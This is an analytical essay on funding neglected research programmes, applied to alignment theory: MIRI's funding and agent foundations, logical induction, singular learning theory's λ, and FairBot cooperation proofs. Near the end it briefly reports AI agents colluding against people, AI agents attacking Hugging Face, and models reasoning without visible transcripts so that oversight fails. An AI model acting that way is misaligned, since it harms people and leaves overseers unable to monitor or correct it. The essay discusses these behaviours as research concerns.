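If completing each programme takes another ten units, a backer could give one unit to all of them and ten more to those that pass. This costs 1,000 + 61 × 10 = 1,610 units and fully funds 12 sound programmes. Giving all 1,000 programmes eleven units each costs 11,000 and funds all 20 sound ones. Spending 1,610 units on programmes chosen at random would fully fund 146, about three of them sound.

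Testing first costs about 134 units per sound programme, compared with 550 for funding everyone. Funding everyone finds eight more sound programmes but costs an extra 9,390 units, or about 1,170 for each of the eight. A backer should pay that only if a sound programme is worth more than that and there is no cheaper way to find those eight.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, the test costs five of the eleven units, leaving six to pay later.

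| Assumption | Chance that a programme which passes is sound | Cost of testing first | Sound programmes funded | Cost of each, testing first | Cost of each, funding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20% | 1,610 | 12 | 134 | 550 |
| Only 5 of the 1,000 are sound | 6% | 1,528 | 3 | 509 | 2,200 |
| 100 of the 1,000 are sound | 57% | 2,050 | 60 | 34 | 110 |
| 20% of unsound programmes pass | 6% | 3,080 | 12 | 257 | 550 |
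| Only 20% of sound programmes pass | 8% | 1,530 | 4 | 383 | 550 |
| The test costs five units | 20% | 5,366 | 12 | 447 | 550 |

Testing first is cheaper per success in every row, so a backer can choose it without knowing the base rate. The base rate matters more for deciding whether to fund any programmes at all, because each success costs 15 times as much when 5 programmes are sound as when 100 are.

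The quality of the test is easier to control. Bem's precognition experiments suggest that a 5% pass rate for unsound programmes is much too optimistic if their own researchers design and run the tests. The saving also shrinks when the test is expensive or most sound programmes can't pass it in time. Neural networks in 1970 and mRNA medicine in 1995 would probably have failed a demanding five-year test.

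The calculation does not include the effect of delay. If a disease is killing people, the harm from waiting for a test before starting larger trials may outweigh the money saved.

### Dividing effort among rivals

When several programmes try to solve the same problem, they compete for researchers, and only one of them has to succeed. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and they all agree that X-rays are more likely to work. If they all use X-rays and the method fails, the problem stays unsolved. Each chemist has made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better to divide the work.

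In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n researchers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited researchers and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumed for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k.

With 100 researchers, k = 0.05, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula assigns 57 researchers to the stronger method and 43 to the weaker one, for an 83% chance of solving the problem. If all 100 used the stronger method, the chance would be 60%.

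Even if a neglected programme looks much less promising than that, with p₂ = 0.02, the best division still gives it 16 researchers, because the last few people on the stronger method barely improve its chance of success. But moving them raises the overall chance of success by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the problem has to be valuable to justify the move. If extra people help more slowly (k = 0.01), all 100 should stay with the stronger method.

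Kitcher also showed that ambition can improve the division of labour. Suppose the chemists want a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some will leave the crowded method for the less crowded one. With p₂ = 0.3, about 72 chemists end up on the more crowded method and 28 on the other, and the group has an 81% chance of success, close to the best possible.

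This doesn't work for the long shot with p₂ = 0.02. Someone who stays with the other 99 has about a 0.6% chance of the prize, while the first person to leave has about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves, even though the group would do best with 16 people on the neglected method. In this model, people work on that method only if someone pays them to or they are stubborn. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s. Kitcher thought geology was better off for this, even if the choice was unreasonable for du Toit himself.

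Scientists compete for something like a prize, because the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this custom, the priority rule, helps allocate resources among research programmes in a way that benefits society. But *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that his argument assumes findings can be replicated, while the rule discourages replication. This is a particular problem for neglected programmes, which often need an outsider to repeat their results before others believe them. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

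### How long to keep rivals going

Kitcher's model doesn't show how researchers learn which method is better. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with computer simulations in which doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, they each give their preferred drug to 1,000 patients, then update their preferences using their own results and those of their colleagues.

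An unlucky run of results can persuade everyone to abandon the new drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that doctors who each heard from only two colleagues took longer to agree than doctors who all shared their results, but were more likely to choose the better drug. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped. In both cases the group kept testing both drugs for longer, which philosophers call transient diversity. The diversity has to be transient because a group that never agrees doesn't get the full benefit of the better drug.

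*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions and found that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the options. With ten doctors, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, those who shared everything chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while those with two contacts each were always right but took 1,977 rounds.

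Zollman's historical example is also doubtful. He argued that research on ulcer bacteria ended because Palmer's 1954 study was so widely influential, but Radomski and colleagues found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that historians will easily find a better example of harm from too much communication.

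The need for a period of diversity is a more robust finding, since it held in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discussed. They suggest preserving diversity by having some researchers continue with options that look worse, or by requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Neglected fields are often small and short of data, so they may be close to the conditions where early agreement is dangerous. But it makes more sense to pay a few people to continue and publish everything than to keep researchers from hearing about one another's results.

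### Designing the grants

A first grant should pay for a test that could change an outsider's mind, and cutting it below that level may waste the money. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until it has enough people. If x is the share of the necessary researchers that it has, it gets

3x² − 2x³

of its full chance of success. With half the researchers it has half its chance, but with a tenth of them it has less than 3%. A backer who can't afford a proper test for every programme should fund fewer of them properly. Choosing among qualified applicants by lot, as Gillies proposed, is one way to do this when there is little evidence to separate them.

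Laboratories with quick tests can try many more ideas. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) studied structural biology laboratories that ran nearly one million trials on more than 300,000 projects between 2000 and 2015, an average of about three per project. Few neglected programmes can test their ideas that quickly.

The grant should last as long as the test, plus some time for delays. DARPA's two-year seed grants suited researchers comparing computer programs, but a two-year grant would have run out before the Perth ulcer trial ended. Reviewers' scores seem to have little predictive value beyond five years, so intermediate tests are more useful for a longer programme than a confident forecast at the start.

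Backers should also decide in advance how many failed tests to allow each programme. In the invented example, failing one test lowers the chance that a programme is sound from 2% to about 0.9%, which is not low enough to rule out another attempt. Retesting the 939 failures would find about five of the eight sound programmes missed the first time. This second round costs about 1,450 units, including ten more for each programme that passes, or about 300 per sound programme found. That figure rises to about 700 in the third round and 1,650 in the fourth. If a success is worth 1,000 units, the backer should stop after three rounds.

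This assumes that the tests are independent, which is not true if a programme keeps failing because it lacks a particular instrument.

The best reviewers of the results are people with relevant skills and no stake in either side. For *H. pylori* that meant microbiologists, and for a claim about excess heat it might mean engineers who build calorimeters. Supporters and critics should both comment on the test beforehand, as they did in the Transparent Psi Project, because objections are much more useful before anyone knows the result.

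Programmes that fail, or are waiting for a tool, can sometimes survive on very little money. Giving each of the 939 failures a tenth of a unit would cost about 94 units, less than 6% of the cost of testing first. In practice a backer would choose a few and pay for a part-time salary, access to equipment or, as CIFAR did, a way for scattered researchers to stay in contact.

If even that is too expensive, the backer can pay someone to preserve the data, samples and methods so that others can resume the work. Later researchers could learn very little from Lykoudis's notes on his ulcer patients because the notes were incomplete.

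## What alignment theory has received and what it has produced

Alignment theory consists of several small programmes that share little beyond the aim of finding mathematics that would help people understand or predict a very capable AI system. They share this aim because tests alone can't cover every situation such a system might meet. A backer could reasonably fund one programme and refuse another, so it helps to look at each one's funding and results separately, as far as the records allow.

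### The main strands

Agent foundations is the best-known research programme in alignment theory. In 2013 it became the main research focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers want a theory of good reasoning and choice for agents that are part of the world they reason about, may be able to change themselves, and never have time to work out everything their beliefs imply. Real AI systems are like this, but in the usual mathematical model, an agent is separate from its environment and only receives observations and sends out actions.

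Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda has a similar aim but relies on learning theory, the mathematics of how well a learner is guaranteed to do after a given amount of experience. As part of it, she and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian reasoner require the true description of the world to be among its hypotheses, which is unrealistic if the world is more complicated than the reasoner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world, and the agent plans for the worst case among the possibilities the hypothesis leaves open.

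In his work on natural abstractions, John Wentworth conjectures that very different minds will arrive at similar concepts, because much of the world can be summarized at a distance by a few facts. From across a room, for example, only a few facts about a gas matter, such as its temperature and pressure, because the movements of single molecules average out. If he is right, an AI system would probably contain concepts close to human ones, and people could refer to them when specifying its goals.

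The Alignment Research Center, founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, wants explanations of a neural network's behaviour that are formal enough for a computer to use. Because a full proof about a large network is usually infeasible, the center is trying to make a weaker kind of argument rigorous. This kind of argument uses a network's weights to estimate what it will do, and someone can revise it after noticing a missing detail. Such an estimate might reveal a rare, disastrous output that no test triggered.

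Singular learning theory comes from statistics. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Alignment researchers hope to use it to detect important changes inside a network while it trains.

### The assessment of 2016

MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. After an unusually thorough review, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead.

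MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them about uncertainty in mathematics. Four advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work, and one of the funder's staff spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. Most reviewers thought the work was competent but not impressive, although one paper, on software that reasons about its own proofs, impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers compared the combined output to what a bright graduate student might produce alone in one to three years. They also largely agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, which makes that condition look much closer to being met than it did in 2016.

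A serious gap in the review was that no outside academic assessed the fifth result, logical induction, which is now probably the best-known product of agent foundations. MIRI had not yet written up the result and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and the staff member reviewed it.

MIRI had also predicted that, without long conversations, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction came true, but if reviewers would have been unimpressed either way, their reaction doesn't help a backer judge whether MIRI had made progress. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said some disagreements would take longer discussion to resolve.

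Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Very few people had worked on alignment for as long as MIRI, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about it longest, was the most favourable. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining why alignment might be difficult.

### Money and people since then

Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI much more money. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) announced $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, close to the amount Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) added about $2.65 million over two years. *2020 updates and strategy* (MIRI, 2020) listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, roughly two-thirds of MIRI's reported support.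 MIRI (2024) reported its highest and lowest yearly spending for 2019 to 2023. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| Year | Support from Open Philanthropy | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | $1.65 million |
| 2016 | $0.5 million | $1.8–2 million (forecast) |
| 2017 | $3.75 million, over three years | – |
| 2019 | $2.65 million, over two years | $5.4–7.7 million |
| 2020 | $4.38 million | $7.7 million |
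| 2022 | – | $5.4 million |
| 2024 | – | $5.6 million (forecast) |

Adding the grants together could count some money twice, because the 2020 figure may include an instalment of the 2019 grant. The spending column covers far more than agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI's largest effort was a separate and mostly secret set of projects. MIRI also paid for some prosaic alignment research, for moving staff during the pandemic and, from 2023, for work on policy and public communication. It expected to have 20 research staff in early 2020, but only some of them worked on agent foundations.

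Comparing alignment theory with prosaic alignment is harder still. In 2016 there was little to compare, and Open Philanthropy noted that nobody yet knew what safety research the leading AI companies would produce. By 2023 OpenAI had a team whose goal was to solve alignment within four years. That team broke up in 2024, around when MIRI was parting with its theorists. One of the OpenAI team's leaders complained that it had struggled to get enough computing power.

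Comparing budgets would exaggerate the difference in effort, because prosaic researchers train and test large models, while theorists mostly need salaries. Counting researchers would be fairer, but AI companies rarely publish how many people work on safety, and some people belong in both groups, such as those who test singular learning theory on language models. Alignment theory is very likely much smaller than prosaic research in 2026, but the available figures are too weak to give a ratio.

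The British government has also taken an interest. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, whose list of research problems in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes measurements from singular learning theory and several of Kosoy's proposals. For example, the institute wants guarantees for learning agents that could run on the hardware used for the largest models, and suggests two of Kosoy's mathematical frameworks as possible starting points. It knows of no earlier work on that question. Being listed is a sign that the institute considers a problem worthwhile, but does not by itself bring funding.

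### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem of how to be uncertain about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the laws of probability require the second to be at least as likely as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this.

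Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a market:

- A theorem-proving program produces a growing list of proved statements, day by day.
- Each day the reasoner sets a price for a share in every statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a belief of 10%.
- Traders see the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the computing time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
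- A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The possibilities at any date are those that the proved statements have not yet ruled out.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

This single condition rules out many mistakes. If a statement costs 50 cents and its denial costs 30 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement means. If a price swings between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader can keep buying low and selling high. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle and become consistent in the long run. For late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents, assuming no efficient method can predict the digits.

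In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that people had proposed for good reasoning of this kind. They designed their method to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed.

They also proved that such a reasoner can exist, by describing how to build one:

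1. Set prices against one trader. Take a market with a single statement, and a trader whose order changes smoothly with the price. If it would buy even at $1, set the price at $1, where a buyer can't profit. If it would sell even at $0, set the price at $0. Otherwise there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells. A similar argument works for many statements. A computer can search for prices close enough to the ideal ones that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, or no more than $1 over all time.
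2. Limit each trader's losses. Give it a budget of b dollars, and shrink any order that could take it over that budget.
3. Combine all efficient traders into one firm. Trader number k with budget b gets a share of 1/2^(k+b) in the firm's orders. With these shares, the losing traders can never cost the firm more than $2 in total. If any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too.
4. Set each day's prices against the firm. Step 1 stops the firm from making unlimited profits, so no efficient trader can make them either.

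The method is impractical because it finds prices by brute force, against a mixture of traders that grows every day. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and have "abysmal runtime". Most of the guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can calculate in general how long the prices will take to become accurate. The method also doesn't help a reasoner choose which questions to think about, which a real system with limited time would have to do.

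Garrabrant and colleagues defended their theory by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their traders, which can correct an inconsistency without making predictions of their own, would inspire practical methods in the same way. They also expected the theory to be useful immediately in economics and game theory, where models often assume that people know every consequence of their beliefs.

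### Measuring complexity with λ

Singular learning theory has produced a measure of a network's complexity, the learning coefficient λ, that researchers can estimate in working networks. It replaces the number of weights, which is a poor measure because many weights may be free to change without affecting what the network does.

Around the best setting of the weights is a region where the loss (the network's average error) is within a small amount ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, which defines λ. A larger λ means that the region shrinks faster and the data constrain the weights more tightly.

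With one weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The interval's width is 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second loss is much flatter near its minimum, so many more values of w are nearly as good as the best one.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data constrain only the sum, and λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights, λ would be 1. In general, λ is d/2 when the data fix all d weights of a model, and any freedom in the weights lowers it.

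The coefficient matters because of how a Bayesian calculation chooses between solutions. After n examples, it gives each setting of the weights a score of e^(−n × loss), multiplied by its initial probability. In a region whose minimum loss is L, only settings within about 1/n of that minimum keep a substantial share, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total score is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

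nL + λ log n,

where a lower value is better. The formula leaves out some smaller terms.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50 (these figures are invented).

| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 445 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 100,691 | Complex |

The preference changes at about 527,000 examples. This is one reason to expect learning to happen in stages, with a sudden move to a more complex solution once there is enough evidence for it. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is preferred, which is why *Patterning* (2026) treats this coefficient as a way to influence which algorithm a network learns. But ordinary training adjusts one network step by step and doesn't perform the Bayesian calculation, so the formula is at best an approximate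 guide to its results.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the standard estimate. A program takes random steps near the trained weights, favouring low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. It then multiplies this average rise by τ, a number that controls how strongly it favours low loss. In the simple examples, the average rise is 1/(2τ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4τ) when it is w⁴, so the method gives the right answers, 1/2 and 1/4.

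### What researchers have measured

Changes in the estimated coefficient have marked stages of learning in small transformers. Researchers have used a version calculated for one part of a network at a time to separate the roles of different parts in models whose workings were already understood. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, the coefficient can also distinguish networks that were trained differently but have similar training losses. By 2026 researchers had applied the coefficient and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a 9-billion-weight model that scores other models' answers.

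Ji and colleagues found a serious problem with the estimates of λ for large models. With standard settings, the random steps changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions. λ describes a tiny region where the predictions barely change, so an estimate that uses such large steps may measure something else. When they restricted the steps enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the assumptions built into the method.

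They therefore designed a more careful test using Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and 154 saved versions from different points in its training. The task was to close nested brackets, and the final model did this correctly 59.5% of the time with four types of bracket. They first interfered with parts of the model to identify a five-stage mechanism that does the task. They then measured how sharply the loss rises with small changes to the weights of each of the model's 144 components.

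If the geometry reflects the mechanism, a component should become more tightly constrained as it becomes more important to the task. Between one saved version and the next, changes in constraint and importance had a median correlation of 0.51, but much of this was a trend across the whole model rather than specific to particular components. The correlation also comes from the loss's ordinary curvature, which researchers measured long before they applied singular learning theory to language models. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, followed changes in importance across the components in general, but it didn't follow the growth of a component already in the mechanism.

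This is decent evidence that the geometry of the loss is connected to what a network computes, but weaker evidence that λ adds much to simpler measures of curvature. The theory is also incomplete even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier formula sometimes gives values far from the known ones, and derives upper bounds for cases the formula doesn't cover.

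Other researchers are using the coefficient to study how particular abilities appear. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network memorises its examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. For alignment, it matters more whether the coefficient can be used to detect that a model is becoming less honest, which UK AISI lists as an open problem.

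### MIRI's verdicts on its own work

In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly secret had "largely failed". This verdict, MIRI's most quoted, did not refer to agent foundations. The secret research aimed to find a new basis for AI that didn't depend on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares didn't know whether it failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave up partly because progress seemed too slow compared with how soon they expected very powerful AI. Outsiders can't check their assessment because MIRI published so little of the work.

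In the same statement, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting pieces of public theory that year. Cartesian frames are a model in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. In 2020, a journal also published a paper by Kosoy on efficient estimates, which seems to be a later version of a draft that had received very mixed reviews in Open Philanthropy's assessment.

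MIRI began to cut back its alignment research soon afterwards. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. Recent language models had also impressed some of them more than they expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in late 2023, and their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected, which made an international agreement to halt development look slightly less unlikely. One person at MIRI disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best.

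The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) praised the team's work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. The leadership had considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Its members planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, one of them wrote that he had been out of a job for more than a month and had not yet secured a grant, and he asked readers to support his work with donations.

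These decisions are stronger evidence about timing than about the quality of the theory. Soares and Yudkowsky had supported the research for years and had every reason to want it to succeed, so their loss of confidence deserves some weight. But they were asking whether it would be ready within about a decade. Someone who expects powerful AI to take longer, or who thinks partial results could help other researchers sooner, could agree with them about its speed and still want to fund it.

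Opinion inside MIRI also remained divided. During the institute's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency among AI researchers, but stressed that this was a personal opinion (MIRI, 2025). Citations and interviews with researchers outside MIRI could help to check this claim about influence.

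## Judging alignment theory by the historical tests

According to MIT Technology Review, AI researchers had "firmly decided" by the 1980s that neural networks were a dead end. Supporters of alignment theory can cite this when experts dismiss the theory. Their strongest argument is that experts rejected a sound programme because it lacked a training method and fast computers, and because they assumed that a proof about simple machines also applied to complicated ones. Experts who now reject alignment theory for being slow and remote from real AI systems might be making a similar mistake, so its neglect is only weak evidence against it.

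That much is right, but the analogy doesn't make the theory more likely to be vindicated, because cold fusion and parapsychology were also neglected and haven't been vindicated. By 1987, neural networks also had NETtalk, a small working example of what their supporters had promised. The later success of neural networks is also the main reason critics give for thinking that agent foundations studied the wrong kind of system.

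### Neglect and merit

Resolution, a large non-profit launched in 2026, argues for alignment theory partly because it is neglected and partly on its merits. Its founders come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They point out that no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". Kitcher's model of chemists gives the argument from neglect some support, since the last few people to join a crowded method add little. That is a reason to fund some alternative, but agent foundations is only one of many.

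Resolution's argument on the merits is that tests can't cover everything a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might encounter, but a theory might give people grounds for confidence before they train one. This argument would be just as strong if theorists were well funded.

Problems with trial and error don't show that theory is the answer. In 2008, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised supporters of neural networks for the same kind of reasoning. According to a summary of his post *Logical or Connectionist AI?* by MinibearRex (2012), its main point is that logical and connectionist AI are only two of many designs, so the failure of one was no evidence for the other. Yudkowsky added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, though he didn't think this proved anything either.

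Yudkowsky's logic was sound, and it now applies to alignment theory. But his post was a poor guide to the future, because a neural network won the ImageNet contest four years later. His defenders say he was attacking bad arguments, not predicting failure, which is a fair reading. Still, he thought about AI for a living and gave little sign of expecting neural networks to succeed. One post isn't enough to judge how well insiders pick winners, but it is a reason to be cautious about their verdicts, including Yudkowsky's later pessimism about agent foundations.

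### The questions, strand by strand

The claim of neglect is now partly out of date. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. In 2016 the same funder declined to give MIRI $1.5 million a year. The new money also pays for experiments, computing and research on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, so the theorists' share is unclear.

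Agent foundations research again has a dedicated team, at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five researchers who will continue MIRI's line of work there, including Scott Garrabrant, who led the paper on logical induction. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which had a total of £27 million available, received more than 800 applications and funded 60 after expert review, in fields that include mathematics and learning theory.

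The table applies the earlier questions to each strand. "Heuristic arguments" is the usual name for the Alignment Research Center's attempt to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

| Question | Agent foundations | Learning-theoretic agenda | Natural abstractions | Heuristic arguments | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it still neglected? | Less than in 2024 | Probably, though UK AISI lists some of its problems | Unclear without budgets | Less than before, as the center is growing | Least of the five |
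| Why do people doubt it? | Slow, and remote from real networks | Few of its learners could run at a useful scale | Real concepts may not meet its conditions | Estimates may not work on large networks | Estimates of λ go wrong in large models |
| What has it predicted? | Theorems about ideal agents, with no clear success on trained networks | Guarantees for ideal learners | Different minds share concepts, which is unsettled | Weights can reveal rare outputs, which is unproven at scale | Learning happens in stages, which is partly confirmed |
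| What is missing? | Good definitions | Efficient algorithms | A way to compare concepts across networks | Proofs of its conjectures | A reliable estimate of λ |
| What did reviewers conclude? | Mostly competent but unimpressive, in 2016 | Very mixed views of an early draft, in 2016 | Not in the 2016 review | Not in the 2016 review | Not in the 2016 review |
| What can outsiders test? | Whether its assumptions fit real agents | Whether its algorithms beat ordinary ones | Whether separately trained networks share concepts | Whether its estimates beat sampling | Whether λ beats simpler measures |

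Singular learning theory does best because people can already measure something in working models, though Ji and colleagues found the measurements unreliable. A low score for the others is weaker evidence because few researchers have worked on each. The 2016 reviewers looked at only two of the five, so it would be unfair to hold their reviews against all of them.

### Theorems have no effect to replicate

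Better experiments can make a claimed effect disappear, as happened with Bem's precognition, but rechecking a correct theorem won't refute it. The theorem can still be useless if its assumptions don't fit real AI systems, so outsiders need to test whether they do.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example from the theory of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but they do cooperate:

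1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes S true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2. In other words, they prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever the axioms prove a statement of that form, they also prove S itself.
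5. A proof of S therefore exists, so both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs. Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of this kind in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

Their work is good evidence that the reasoning is correct, but not that it applies to today's AI agents. A language model is not a short program and doesn't make decisions by searching for proofs in arithmetic, and a rival usually can't inspect its weights. Even for simple programs, a practical FairBot has to limit the length of its proof search. Andrew Critch showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could use that ability to collude against people.

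A theorem by Richens and Everitt is easier to connect with real systems. It covers agents that keep choosing well when someone changes the causes at work in their environment. Anyone who knows such an agent's goal can infer its causal model from its choices alone.

Suppose an agent has to give one medicine to a group of patients. Medicine A cures a share a of one type of patient and nobody else, and medicine B cures a share b of the other type and nobody else. If a fraction α of the group is of the first type, A cures αa of the group and B cures (1 − α)b. A good agent changes its choice where these are equal:

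αa = (1 − α)b, so a ÷ b = (1 − α) ÷ α.

If it changes at α = 0.25, it is acting as though A works three times as well on its type of patient as B does on the other type.

Researchers could try this on an AI agent and check whether the inferred model predicts the agent's choices in new situations. The theorem assumes that they can observe the agent's policy exactly and as often as they like. Levine lists a version for limited, noisy observations as an open problem. The theorem also doesn't show whether or how the agent stores the model internally. A successful test would still provide the kind of evidence that most of alignment theory lacks.

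### Assuming too little or too much

Anyone working on alignment has to guess what future AI systems will be like. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an online essay, describes a trade-off in making these guesses. Extra assumptions make it easier to prove or measure something, but the results are worthless if the assumptions are false.

The essay argues that agent foundations assumed too little. Much of the work assumed only that future systems would pursue some goal as effectively as possible, which was not enough to solve anything. The essay recommends assuming that these systems will be neural networks and looking for general facts about how networks learn. Singular learning theory is an example of this approach.

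Some evidence suggests that networks learn many separate skills, with the most useful first. If so, a network is unlikely to acquire a small, powerful "core of intelligence" late in training, because it would have learned something so useful earlier. Experiments can test that claim, which bears on whether AI systems will make the sudden jump in ability that several agent-foundations researchers fear. The essay concedes that this kind of research can't settle what goal an AI system should have.

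Harsher critics are only partly right that theorists carried on after their expectations had failed. Early work sometimes gave agents unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary with the world, and neural networks have neither. Theorists planned to remove those assumptions, much as Newton planned to replace his point-like planets, and logical induction removed one of them. But Newton's programme later led to the prediction of a comet's return. Agent foundations has no comparable success with a trained network, so by Lakatos's definitions it has yet to make empirical progress.

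A reader of the essay defended agent foundations by arguing that an aligned neural network might build a successor that works quite differently, and that alignment would then have to survive the change. This is possible, but nobody can test a theory on such a successor today because none exists.

There is more direct evidence that trial and error could fail. Levine notes that after AI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so a method of supervision that works on one generation may stop working on the next. This doesn't show that theory would do better, though, and Resolution itself says that no theoretical non-profit has yet affected how companies build their largest models.

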